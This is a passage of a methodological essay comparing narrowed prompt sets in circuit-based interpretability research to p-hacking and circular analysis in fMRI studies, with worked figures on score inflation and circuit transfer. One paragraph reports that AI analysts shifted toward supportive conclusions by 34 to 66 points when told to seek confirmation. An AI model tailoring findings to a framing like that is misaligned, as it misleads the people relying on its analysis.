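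Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed the problem because some published correlations between brain activity and personality measures looked too high, reaching 0.96. Two noisy measures cannot normally correlate that strongly, even if the underlying traits correlate perfectly. The highest correlation one should expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is roughly how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. With reliabilities of about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI, the limit is around 0.75.

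Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated their correlations, and received replies for 53. In 28 of these papers, the researchers had correlated every voxel with a personality measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those same voxels. Most of the implausibly high values came from these 28 papers. Vul and colleagues reproduced the effect by comparing temperature readings from a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 financial instruments over ten trading days. When they kept only the best matches, the average correlation was −0.87.

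Selection can also create an apparent difference between groups. One study in the survey reported that activity in the insula, a brain region, correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03). The researchers had picked the location because of its correlation in men, which inflated only the men's figure and could have produced the same contrast from random data.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, published the same year, Kriegeskorte and colleagues found the problem well beyond personality research. Of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to tell.

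They also tried circular analysis on real data and on random numbers. For the real data, people in a scanner had looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team first used all the data to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. They then split the data into a training half and a test half, and checked whether brain activity in the test half revealed what kind of object the person was seeing and which judgement they were making. Accuracy was above 90% for both, against 50% for guessing, but it was just as high on the random numbers. When the team selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy also fell to chance for the type of judgement, but was about 75% for the type of object.

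One of the two apparent findings was an artefact, and the other was real but exaggerated. The original analysis had kept separate training and test data, but this didn't help because the voxels had already been chosen using both halves of the data.

Correcting for the number of tests does not solve this problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B, and located it with a properly corrected test. Because they had selected its voxels for high activity under A, the region appeared significantly more active under A than B in 20 of 100 runs, instead of the expected 5. The corrected test was valid evidence that the region contained some activity, but the correction did not remove the bias from the later comparison. Researchers can avoid this bias by selecting voxels on one part of the data and measuring on another, or by choosing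 a region on anatomical grounds.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish this kind of distortion from selective reporting of results that are accurate in themselves. They think both biases deserve wider debate, but their paper covers only the distortion.

Critics mostly accepted the mechanism but disputed how much attention it deserved. Nichols and Poline, in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations"* (2009), called the argument overstated, said its valid points were already familiar to the field, and objected to the demand that authors retract or restate their results. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations"* (2009) similarly describes the problem as a type of selection bias that is neither new nor unique to fMRI. That is true, which makes it odd that 42% of the papers in leading journals still had the problem.

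### Making the other analyses visible

Researchers can test how much analysis choices matter by giving many independent teams the same data and question. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams investigated whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, according to the summary in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave one fMRI dataset to 70 teams. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this study as an influential demonstration that different groups get different results from the same data and research question.

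Some of the disagreement in such studies may arise because teams choose different estimands, the exact quantities they set out to measure. A team that reports the difference in the probability of a red card and one that reports an odds ratio can both be right. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance and had AI systems do about 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees. The results still varied widely, and the AI analysts often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Telling them to look for confirmation, rather than that the hypothesis was implausible, raised the share of supportive conclusions by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

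It is less clear how far human analysts' beliefs affect their results. Bertran and colleagues note that in earlier studies with human teams, analysts' prior beliefs about the hypothesis had little connection with what they found. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) describes a study of 42 teams who analysed whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support, while those opposed tended to find that it reduced support. These findings may differ because people hold attitudes to immigration more strongly than guesses about how a test will turn out.

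Recruiting dozens of teams takes months or years, so methodologists have developed ways for a single team to show what other reasonable analyses would have found. In a multiverse analysis, the researchers list the reasonable options at each step, run every combination, and report all the results. With three ways to measure the outcome, two rules for excluding participants, and four sets of control variables, there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 analyses. If 22 of them find an effect in the same direction, the finding does not depend much on the choices. If only the published analysis is statistically significant, readers should probably ignore it.

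A specification curve is a graph of such results. The upper part shows every estimate in order from lowest to highest, usually with its margin of error, and the lower part marks which choices produced each one. Readers can see, for instance, that all the high estimates come from analyses that leave out a certain control variable. Bertran and colleagues draw one for analyses of whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely. The estimates run from negative to positive, and the analyses differ in the number of control variables, the type of regression and whether they pool data from several years.

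Simmons and colleagues recommend specification curves particularly for existing datasets, where it is too late to register a plan before data collection. But someone still has to list the reasonable options, and a researcher who knows the results can include many variants that agree with the preferred answer and leave out a few that do not. Agreement among many analyses also doesn't help if they all share the same mistake, such as selecting voxels using the same data as the test.

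### How much damage p-hacking does

The most quoted figure in this debate, 60.7% (often rounded to 61%), comes from the 2011 simulations. It is the chance of a significant result when there is no effect and the researcher uses all four freedoms. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the simulations to suggest a high risk, or even a high rate, of false positives in psychology. But the share of published findings that are false also depends on how often researchers test true hypotheses.

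Suppose that every researcher uses all four freedoms, every test of a real effect gives a significant result, and journals publish all significant results and nothing else. If half of all tested hypotheses are true, about 38% of published findings will be false. If 90% are true, the figure is 6%, and if 10% are true, it is 85%. Two people can therefore accept the same simulations but disagree about how much of the psychology literature is false, because one thinks psychologists mostly test plausible ideas and the other thinks they mostly test unlikely ones.

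Researchers have tried to measure p-hacking directly from published p-values. Real effects tend to produce many very small p-values, whereas p-hacking should produce a cluster just below 0.05. However, the right p-values are hard to collect. *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking* examined 30 papers from a set whose p-values had been collected by software, and found many values unrelated to the main hypothesis. For example, a paper about music and verbal learning included a tiny p-value showing only that participants had learned something. Including such values in the analysis makes a literature look more reliable than it is.

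Miao and colleagues found a lower figure. They used AI agents to generate a wide range of plausible analyses for the immigration question and checked where the human teams' results fell within it. If the teams had chosen their analyses without regard to the results, about 5% of those they reported should have been among the most extreme 5%. Instead, 13.5% were, and 1.8% were among the most extreme 1%. Miao and colleagues take this as a reason to worry about selective reporting, especially now that an AI agent can complete an analysis in 15 minutes for less than two dollars. But it also suggests that most of the teams reported fairly ordinary analyses, unlike the simulated researcher who tries everything. However, the teams knew that others were analysing the same data, and may have been more careful than researchers who work alone and need a significant result to publish.

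## Whether narrowing a task is the same kind of bias

Narrowing a task until a clean circuit appears closely resembles p-hacking, in that a researcher makes a defensible choice, looks at the result, and can then choose again. Narrowing can mislead people by inflating a circuit's score, changing what the score refers to, or giving a false impression of how many behaviours have clean circuits. Of these problems, only inflated scores arise in much the same way as false findings in psychology, and they are also the easiest to fix.

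### Inflated scores

Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a prompt set. On every version, the circuit has a true faithfulness of 0.60, which is the score it would get with unlimited prompts of that kind. Each version contains a limited number of prompts, so the measured scores vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of the ten scores will be close to 0.60, but the best will probably be about 0.75. If the researcher reports only the best version, the circuit will seem to recover three quarters of the behaviour instead of three fifths.

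Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis. Someone who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is probably due in part to a lucky error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. In the circuit example, the expected best score among ten versions is therefore 0.60 + 1.54 × 0.10 = 0.754. If the researcher then tests the chosen version on fresh prompts, the expected score is 0.60 again, because the new errors didn't influence the choice.

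The inflation depends heavily on the number of prompts. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if 25 prompts give a standard deviation of 0.10, 2,500 prompts give 0.01. The table shows the expected best score in both cases when the true value is always 0.60.

| Prompt sets tried | Best score with 25 prompts in each | Best score with 2,500 prompts in each |
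|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.612 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.615 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.625 |

Ben-Haim's notes also give two reasons the inflation may be smaller in practice. One is that errors are often positively correlated. A researcher who narrows a task usually drops some prompts from the previous version and keeps the rest, so a lucky batch of prompts raises several scores together. If the errors in the ten versions had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the best score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.75.

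The other reason is that some options are better. Suppose the true faithfulness is 0.90 on one version and 0.60 on the other nine. The better version will score highest about nine times in ten, and the top score will be too high by only about 0.03 on average. The researcher has found prompts on which the circuit is more faithful, and the result will hold on fresh prompts of the same kind. But the score may no longer describe the task the researcher set out to explain.

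### A changed estimand

If a circuit scores 0.95 on the 40% of a task that the researcher kept and 0.20 on the other 60%, its score on the whole task is about 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50. The researcher can correctly claim that the circuit carries out the behaviour on the kept prompts, but not that it carries out the whole task. Testing the circuit on more prompts from the same templates will not reveal its failure on the rest of the task, because it will score 0.95 on those prompts too.

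Narrowing a task leaves the measurement accurate but changes the estimand, the quantity being estimated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a different kind of failure from estimation error. In one of its examples, researchers show that a simple classifier can predict a concept from a network's activations, and they report this as evidence that the network computes the concept. More data would make their measurement more precise, but it still wouldn't show whether the network computes the concept.

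The figure of 0.50 also relies on an assumption. Faithfulness is a ratio, so its value on the whole task is a weighted average in which prompts count for more if the model has a stronger preference on them:

f = (w₁d₁f₁ + w₂d₂f₂) / (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the kept and discarded prompts, f₁ and f₂ are the circuit's scores on them, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences in the metric between the full model and the empty circuit. If d₁ and d₂ are equal, they cancel out and f is 0.50. If d₁ is twice d₂, f rises to 0.88 / 1.4 = 0.63, although the circuit still does badly on most of the prompts. Researchers who keep the prompts the model handles well will tend to have a larger d₁. Even a score for the whole task can therefore overstate how well a narrow circuit does, so it helps to see the scores for the two parts separately.

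It is also unclear what the 40% is a percentage of. A pollster can sample from a list of real people, but nobody has a list of every sentence that calls for indirect object identification. If the kept prompts made up only 5% of such sentences, the same circuit would score about 0.24 overall, again assuming equal denominators. Measuring how faithful a circuit is on a task therefore requires deciding which prompts belong to the task and how common each kind is.

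Philosophers of science have made a similar point about mechanisms in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls it a truism that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and adds that relevance to the phenomenon determines what is part of the mechanism. On this view, a researcher who narrows the prompts has picked a new phenomenon, and different heads may be relevant to it. This is a problem only if the researcher keeps the old name. For example, the acronym study found a circuit for rare three-letter acronyms, so calling it "the acronym circuit" would be too broad.

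*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares interpretability to cognitive science, which has long overrepresented English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Studies of these speakers may have described them correctly and still been a poor guide to human cognition. Trott mainly asks whether a circuit found in one model exists in others, but notes that the choice of prompts makes it even harder to say what a finding generalises to.

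Narrowing can also make a good fit less informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for questions about a network, such as how the output would change if someone set a component to a certain value. If at least one explanation answers every question exactly, removing questions may let more explanations fit but never rules any out. The same seems to hold for prompts, provided that researchers ablate in the same way throughout. A circuit that matches the model on every prompt also matches it on any subset, but other circuits may match only on that subset.

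Narrowing a task can also help rule out an explanation. In the docstring study, Heimersheim and Janiak narrowed the task with new prompts on which two methods the model might be using gave different answers, so the results could count against one of them. A researcher who only drops prompts can't rule out any method that fit the original set.

### Selection across studies

Suppose researchers examine 50 behaviours and find clean circuits for five of them. They publish a paper on each of the five, with accurate scores and modest claims, and don't mention the other 45. Each paper is correct, but someone who reads all five will see a clean circuit every time and may conclude that language models are much tidier than they are.

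Changing the estimand makes this worse. If the researchers also find clean circuits for parts of ten other behaviours, and name each circuit after the whole behaviour, there will be 15 papers, and readers will count three times as many behaviours with clean circuits as there are.

Attempts to replicate published psychology studies have exposed a lot of selection. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Replications fail this way when journals have selected results that owed much to chance. But in the example with 50 behaviours, all five circuits would replicate, so the literature could be misleading even if every replication succeeded. Readers would need to know about the other 45 attempts to see the problem.

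How much this matters depends on the claim. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. One good case is enough for such a claim, no matter how many attempts failed. They found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it often represents candidate rhymes before it starts the second line. They saw signs of this planning in about half of the poems they looked at. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or their tools missed it. The evidence that Claude sometimes plans its rhymes is therefore much stronger than any estimate of how often it does.

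Claims about the future of interpretability usually require more than showing that some readable circuits exist. Someone who hopes to check a model for dangerous behaviour by reading its circuits has to know what share of behaviours have readable circuits, and five successes from an unknown number of attempts are very weak evidence about that share.

### How far the comparison with p-hacking goes

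Narrowing a task has the same basic structure as a forking path. The researcher would have kept the first set of prompts if it had produced a clean circuit, so the choice of prompts depends on the results even if the researcher runs the final experiment honestly. As in psychology, researchers don't normally count the earlier versions.

P-hacking raises a known error rate, but most circuit studies have no null hypothesis or p-value, so there is no 5% error rate to inflate and no significance threshold to divide by the number of attempts. A faithfulness score that is too high by 0.15 is more like the inflated correlations in brain imaging.

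Researchers could introduce a null hypothesis, though, and more easily than in most sciences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests repeating the whole analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights. If r of B random copies score at least as well as the real network, then

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. As a test case, the paper trained simple classifiers to predict whether a film review was positive, using the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. The classifiers did far better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT, so their accuracy was no evidence that training had taught BERT anything about sentiment.

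For a study that narrowed its task, the comparison would be fair only if the researchers narrowed the task for the random networks too. On prompts with two names, a random network ranks the right name higher about half the time. If a researcher removes the prompts it gets wrong, the network will appear to do the task perfectly, even on new prompts that have gone through the same filter. In this extreme case, the filter has created the entire behaviour, and someone could still look for a circuit that explains it.

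Circuit researchers can also collect new data much more easily than psychologists can. A psychologist who suspects that a result was luck has to recruit more people, whereas a circuit researcher can generate another 10,000 prompts from the same templates in moments. Circuit researchers therefore have little excuse for reporting a score that depends on which 25 prompts happened to be in the sample.

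However, cheap experiments also make it easier to search for a good result. Vaccaro makes this argument about behavioural experiments on AI agents, where trying another set-up takes seconds and costs pennies. In one simulation, Vaccaro tested for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could report only three models that show human-like anchoring and make the finding look robust. Circuit experiments on a model as small as GPT-2 small are similarly cheap and involve at least as many choices.

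Easy-to-generate prompts seem to reduce score inflation more than they add to it. In the table above, going from 10 to 100 prompt sets adds 0.10 to the best score if each set has 25 prompts, but using 2,500 prompts per set removes nearly all of the inflation. When the estimand changes, easy-to-generate prompts seem to do more harm than good. The more subsets of a task a researcher can search, the more likely the circuit really does well on one of them, and extra prompts from that subset will only make its high score look more convincing.

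### The case against narrowing

Some critics within AI safety accuse interpretability researchers of something close to p-hacking. A network has a vast number of neurons, weights and possible subnetworks, and the critics say researchers have picked out a few that seem to work together and proposed an explanation of what they do, without correcting for how many they could have picked. They make a similar criticism of how researchers choose tasks. Papers rarely explain the choice, and many of the tasks have such simple solutions that a person can guess the mechanism in advance, which won't be possible for the behaviours that matter for safety. The critics also worry that if everyone shows their best examples, the field will reward methods for their best results instead of their typical ones.

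Researchers do have a lot to choose from, because even a short list of plausible edges can be combined into an enormous number of circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists circuit discovery among the methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks, which shows that a convincing explanation of a subnetwork isn't enough on its own to establish that the explanation is correct.

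But correcting for multiple testing would solve less of the problem than the critics' wording suggests. A correction doesn't show whether a claim is broader than the prompts it was tested on, or whether the chosen tasks are typical. The critics' simpler request, that researchers explain how they selected their tasks, would help more, because readers could better judge how far a handful of successes generalises.

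The critics want exploratory research to continue, as long as researchers say that it is exploratory. They also praise some circuit studies, including the one on indirect object identification, for their careful ablation tests. Their main complaint is that the field devotes too much effort to toy problems and too little to showing that its explanations are useful.

### Narrowing as decomposition

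The best defence of narrowing is that the original task may have been badly defined. People used to treat diabetes as a single disease. In type 1, the body largely stops making insulin, while in type 2 it responds poorly to the insulin it has. A study that averages over all diabetics will describe neither group well, and a researcher who studies only type 1 is not leaving out other patients just because they spoil the result.

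A language model could similarly use different mechanisms for prompts that people put under one heading. Rai and colleagues found signs of this in some standard tasks. Suppose a model uses one mechanism for half of a task's prompts and another for the rest, and the circuit for each scores 0.95 on its own half and 0.10 on the other. Each circuit scores about 0.53 on the whole task. A researcher could combine them into one circuit that scores well on the whole task, but might mistake two simple mechanisms for a single complicated one. Splitting the task would give a more accurate account of the model.

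Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They point out that the search for a mechanism typically starts with identifying and describing the phenomenon, and they recommend studying how a model behaves in edge cases and where it breaks down. If that work shows that a task was really two tasks, it would be odd to keep the original definition.

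However, Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They think the best way to divide it depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. This gives researchers more freedom to study a narrow task, but it also weakens the argument from decomposition. If a task can be divided in many acceptable ways, a clean circuit for one part is only weak evidence that the model itself treats that part differently.

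Even circuits that look quite different may implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small models a copying task in which a sequence of tokens appears twice and the model has to continue the second copy. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare tokens to common ones, and searched for circuits three times in each model for each band and for a mixed control set, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger.

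Edges that appeared only in one frequency band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most bands shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same band gave different circuits. A researcher who had narrowed the task to rare tokens could therefore easily have reported a special circuit for them. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this misleading appearance of separate circuits *phantom specialisation*. Their tests did find a difference in small transformers that had learned two separate rules, so the methods can detect separate mechanisms, at least in a simple case. The researchers did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside individual components.

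Rai and colleagues checked for a related problem by comparing their method of grouping prompts with random splits. The method groups prompts by which edges matter most for each one, then looks for a separate circuit for each group. They tried it on seven pairs of task variants that seemed to use different mechanisms, because neither variant's circuit worked well on the other. In four pairs, each group's circuit clearly covered a different variant, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. But random groups also produced an apparent boundary in two of the seven pairs. On pairs where at least one variant's circuit worked on the other, the method did not consistently find more structure than random splitting.

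This kind of control seems essential for anyone who defends narrowing as decomposition. If a random 40% of the prompts gives an equally clean circuit, the researcher has not found a natural part of the task. The researcher also has to examine the other 60%. If those prompts have a clean circuit of their own, the original task probably combined two mechanisms. If no way of dividing them gives a clean circuit, the researcher has probably just found the easy part of the task.

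### Starting with the easy cases

A different defence is that interpretability is too young for the standards of a mature science. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that new fields often begin with qualitative discoveries, and researchers only learn later what to measure. Biologists saw cells long before they could use cell counts in medicine. A significance test helps researchers decide between a few known hypotheses, but in a new field they don't yet know which hypotheses to consider.

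Olah and Jermyn propose that qualitative researchers look for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. When Robert Hooke drew cells in the seventeenth century, he was clearly looking at something real. They point out that this would be true even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them. That seems right, and it is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking when the claim is only that something exists.

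It works less well for a circuit on a narrow task because the structure could come from the prompts. Olah and Jermyn themselves raise a similar problem with saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network. Some of these maps look impressively structured mainly because the original image was. In a circuit study, the researcher supplies a template in which every name has a fixed place and a three-step rule gives the answer. If the circuit has three neat stages at those places, some of the neatness may come from the template.

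By this standard, the most convincing parts of the IOI circuit are the negative and backup heads, which nobody would have designed. They would be hard to explain as products of the template, and a researcher who only wanted a tidy story would have preferred to leave them out.

Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, but they don't think more statistics would necessarily help. They criticise papers that define a metric and measure it carefully without checking whether it tracks the property of interest. They also say that summary statistics once misled their own team about a training method until they looked at individual examples. Their criticism could apply to faithfulness too, because a precise, unbiased faithfulness score is of limited use if a circuit can score highly without describing how the model works.

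The history of physics suggests that starting with an easy case is sensible if researchers then test how far the explanation extends and publish the failures. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen, the simplest element, and nobody accuses Bohr of cherry-picking. Physicists went on to try the model on helium, where it failed, and the failure helped to show that they needed a different theory.

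### When to stop narrowing

Some narrowing is clearly legitimate. One proposed test is that narrowing is sound if the rule for when to stop doesn't depend on how clean the circuit looks. A researcher who restricts the names to single tokens and then searches for a circuit would pass this test, but one who keeps dropping templates until the circuit looks clean would fail it.

The proposal works well against inflated scores. Suppose again that the true faithfulness is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.10, and that a researcher tries one prompt set after another until a score exceeds 0.75. Each set has about a 7% chance of passing, so if the errors are independent, the researcher has a 50% chance of finding one that passes within ten attempts. The passing score will average about 0.79, whereas a researcher who stops for a reason unrelated to the score will report 0.60 on average.

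A study can mislead even if its researchers narrow the task without looking at a circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues presented their acronym filters as decisions made before the circuit search, but the filters still exclude "CEO". Researchers can also remove the prompts that a model gets wrong before they look at a circuit, but models may succeed most reliably on prompts where a single mechanism dominates. If so, this filter would favour clean circuits.

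The rule would also forbid some good research. The IOI team changed their counterfactual prompts because of how the circuit looked, and they were right to, since the first prompts leaked information about the repeated name. Splitting a task by mechanism also requires looking at the circuits. Rai and colleagues' grouping method is automatic, but it still requires a number of groups. When an automatic criterion divided their smaller datasets too finely, they set the number to match the variants they had put in. They could do this only because they already knew how many variants there were, which researchers studying a new behaviour will not know.

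It may be better to ask whether the reason for a restriction would convince someone who had not seen the circuit. Anyone who reads the IOI team's first prompts can confirm that they leaked information, and the reason for the extra arguments in the docstring study is just as easy to check. "These templates gave a messier circuit" would not convince such a person, and a researcher with no better reason should at least report the score on the dropped templates.

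Even this version of the test applies to only one study at a time. A team could have good reasons for every restriction, describe each circuit as narrowly as the evidence requires, and still publish only the five behaviours out of 50 for which it found a clean circuit.

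## Whether circuits found on narrow prompts hold on wider ones

A researcher who has narrowed a task can test how well the resulting circuit generalises by running it on other prompts. Several teams have done this, often with circuits that others had found, and their results look contradictory. One team reports that a circuit generalises better than expected, another that most circuits lose faithfulness on close variants of the task they were found on, and a third that circuits with mostly different edges carry out the same computation. Much of the disagreement comes from the teams' different criteria for whether a circuit holds up.

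### Rare failures within the original task

A circuit can fail even on prompts built from the same templates researchers used to find it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for such failures in the published circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstrings. They drew a million pairs of original and counterfactual prompts at random. For each pair, they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the counterfactual prompt, then measured how much the resulting predictions differed from the full model's. Their measure was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

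For IOI and docstrings, the worst pairs were more than five standard deviations from the average. That alone is not very alarming, because the largest of a million draws from a normal distribution is typically almost five standard deviations above the mean. But the standard deviations were themselves large, and the researchers concluded that these two circuits fail to behave like the model even on ordinary prompts from the original task that nobody had altered to cause trouble. The greater-than circuit did best, with much milder worst cases.

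How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Failures on a few hundred prompts in a million barely affect an average, so the circuit may still describe well how the model usually does the task. It is much less useful for predicting the rare cases in which a model does something dangerous.

Very bad scores on single prompts can also be misleading. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examines a prompt on which a circuit's faithfulness was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1, even though the researchers had searched for the circuit on that prompt alone. Scores this extreme usually came from prompts on which the full model's own preference was close to zero. Faithfulness divides by that preference, so a modest gap became a very large one. KL divergence has no such denominator, so this does not explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found.

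### Prompts that break the algorithm

Wang and colleagues tested their account of IOI by repeating the right name in the prompt. If GPT-2 small works by discarding any name that occurs twice, this should cause errors. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones, which supports the account. But it still ranked the right name higher on more than three quarters of the prompts. The account doesn't explain this, because an algorithm that discards repeated names would discard both.

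Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They built 200 prompts of each of two new types. A DoubleIO prompt mentions the indirect object twice, by adding "Mary was happy" after the opening clause about the store. A TripleIO prompt also adds the sentence "Mary sat on a bench" before the last one. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

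| Measure | Ordinary IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of the original circuit | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |
| Logit difference in the original circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Logit difference in the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |

The model performs worse on the new prompts, but the circuit's performance barely drops. On TripleIO prompts, the circuit favours "Mary" more than two and a half times as strongly as the model it is supposed to describe.

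Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers evaluate circuits. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive input only from the second mention of the subject, "John", because no other position had much effect on ordinary prompts. On a DoubleIO prompt, the full model also detects the repetition of "Mary", and one of the S-Inhibition Heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names. When researchers test the circuit alone, they ablate the paths that carry the signal about "Mary". The circuit then detects only the repetition of "John", suppresses "John", and gives the right answer almost every time.

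The team calls this *S2 Hacking*, where S2 stands for the second mention of the subject. The effect is a by-product of the ablation and does not occur in the full model. The templates had hidden it because the only repeated name in every ordinary IOI prompt is the wrong answer, so whether a circuit can detect other repetitions makes no difference.

Nainani and colleagues then used the original study's path patching method to look for circuits for the new prompts. All 26 heads and 110 edges of the original circuit were still important. They found no new heads and had to add only 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. The added edges carry information from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. With these edges, the circuits favoured "Mary" less, and faithfulness was about 0.77 for DoubleIO and 0.79 for TripleIO.

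The paper can therefore report both full reuse of the components and poor faithfulness, because the model uses the same heads on the new prompts but the original circuit leaves out connections that matter there. Anyone who checked only whether the circuit gave the right answer would have concluded that it worked perfectly on the new prompts, even though it no longer described how the model handled them.

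The new prompts are still very similar to the old ones, with the same two names and one or two short sentences added. The extended circuits also leave about a fifth of the model's logit difference unexplained. It is also unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. One clue is that a Previous Token Head attends mainly to whichever name came first, and both the model and the circuit do better when that name is the right one.

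### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues ran the largest test of transfer between versions of a task. They used GPT-2 small and two larger models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four tasks were IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding, in which the model is given a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output the contents of one box.

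They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing one feature at a time. For instance, they replaced the names in IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y", added a third person, or changed which item in a list of eight the question was about. For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the top 5% of edges, and then tested the circuit on 200 new prompts of the same variant and of related ones.

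A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than a set margin. The researchers set the margin by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and measuring how much a circuit's score varied by chance. It was typically 5.6 percentage points. The table gives the results for 136 pairs of variants, counting each pair once per model.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
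|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only about a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Three quarters of the pairs came from entity binding, so the overall rate mostly reflects that task. The rate was lower for IOI, at 3 of 21 pairs, while all the sequence completion pairs transferred.

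Some circuits scored much lower on prompts that differed from those they were found on. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit for the eighth item scored 0.93 on them. The order of the names also mattered in GPT-2 small. A circuit found on prompts that mention the right name first scored 0.52 on prompts that mention it second, compared with 0.85 for a circuit found on those prompts. A researcher whose templates used only one order would have had no reason to suspect this drop.

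Four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions were IOI pairs, and three of those paired names with letters, one in each model. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. Rai and colleagues regard failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that variants of a task can rely on different mechanisms. If a pair fails in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

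The test has weaknesses that could raise or lower the counts. It counts only low scores as failures, although a score well above 1 also means the circuit is unfaithful. In Qwen, a circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two and still counted as a successful transfer. By the same rule, the original IOI circuit would have passed on DoubleIO prompts, because its score there, 1.285, is not lower than 0.77.

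A circuit that does well can also fail under this rule. In one of the seven pairs, the transferred circuit scored 0.96 and the variant's own circuit 1.08, so the circuit that failed was closer to the ideal. Some other failures were tiny. None of the circuits for addition lost more than about three points, but their scores varied so little that even a loss that small could count as a failure. The margin also accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts, although a second search on new prompts of the same variant would have found a somewhat different circuit.

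The exact counts therefore deserve less weight than the largest losses. Those losses are too big to be noise, and they occur when the variant changes where the relevant information appears in the prompt or what type of answer the model has to produce.

### One faithful circuit for two mechanisms

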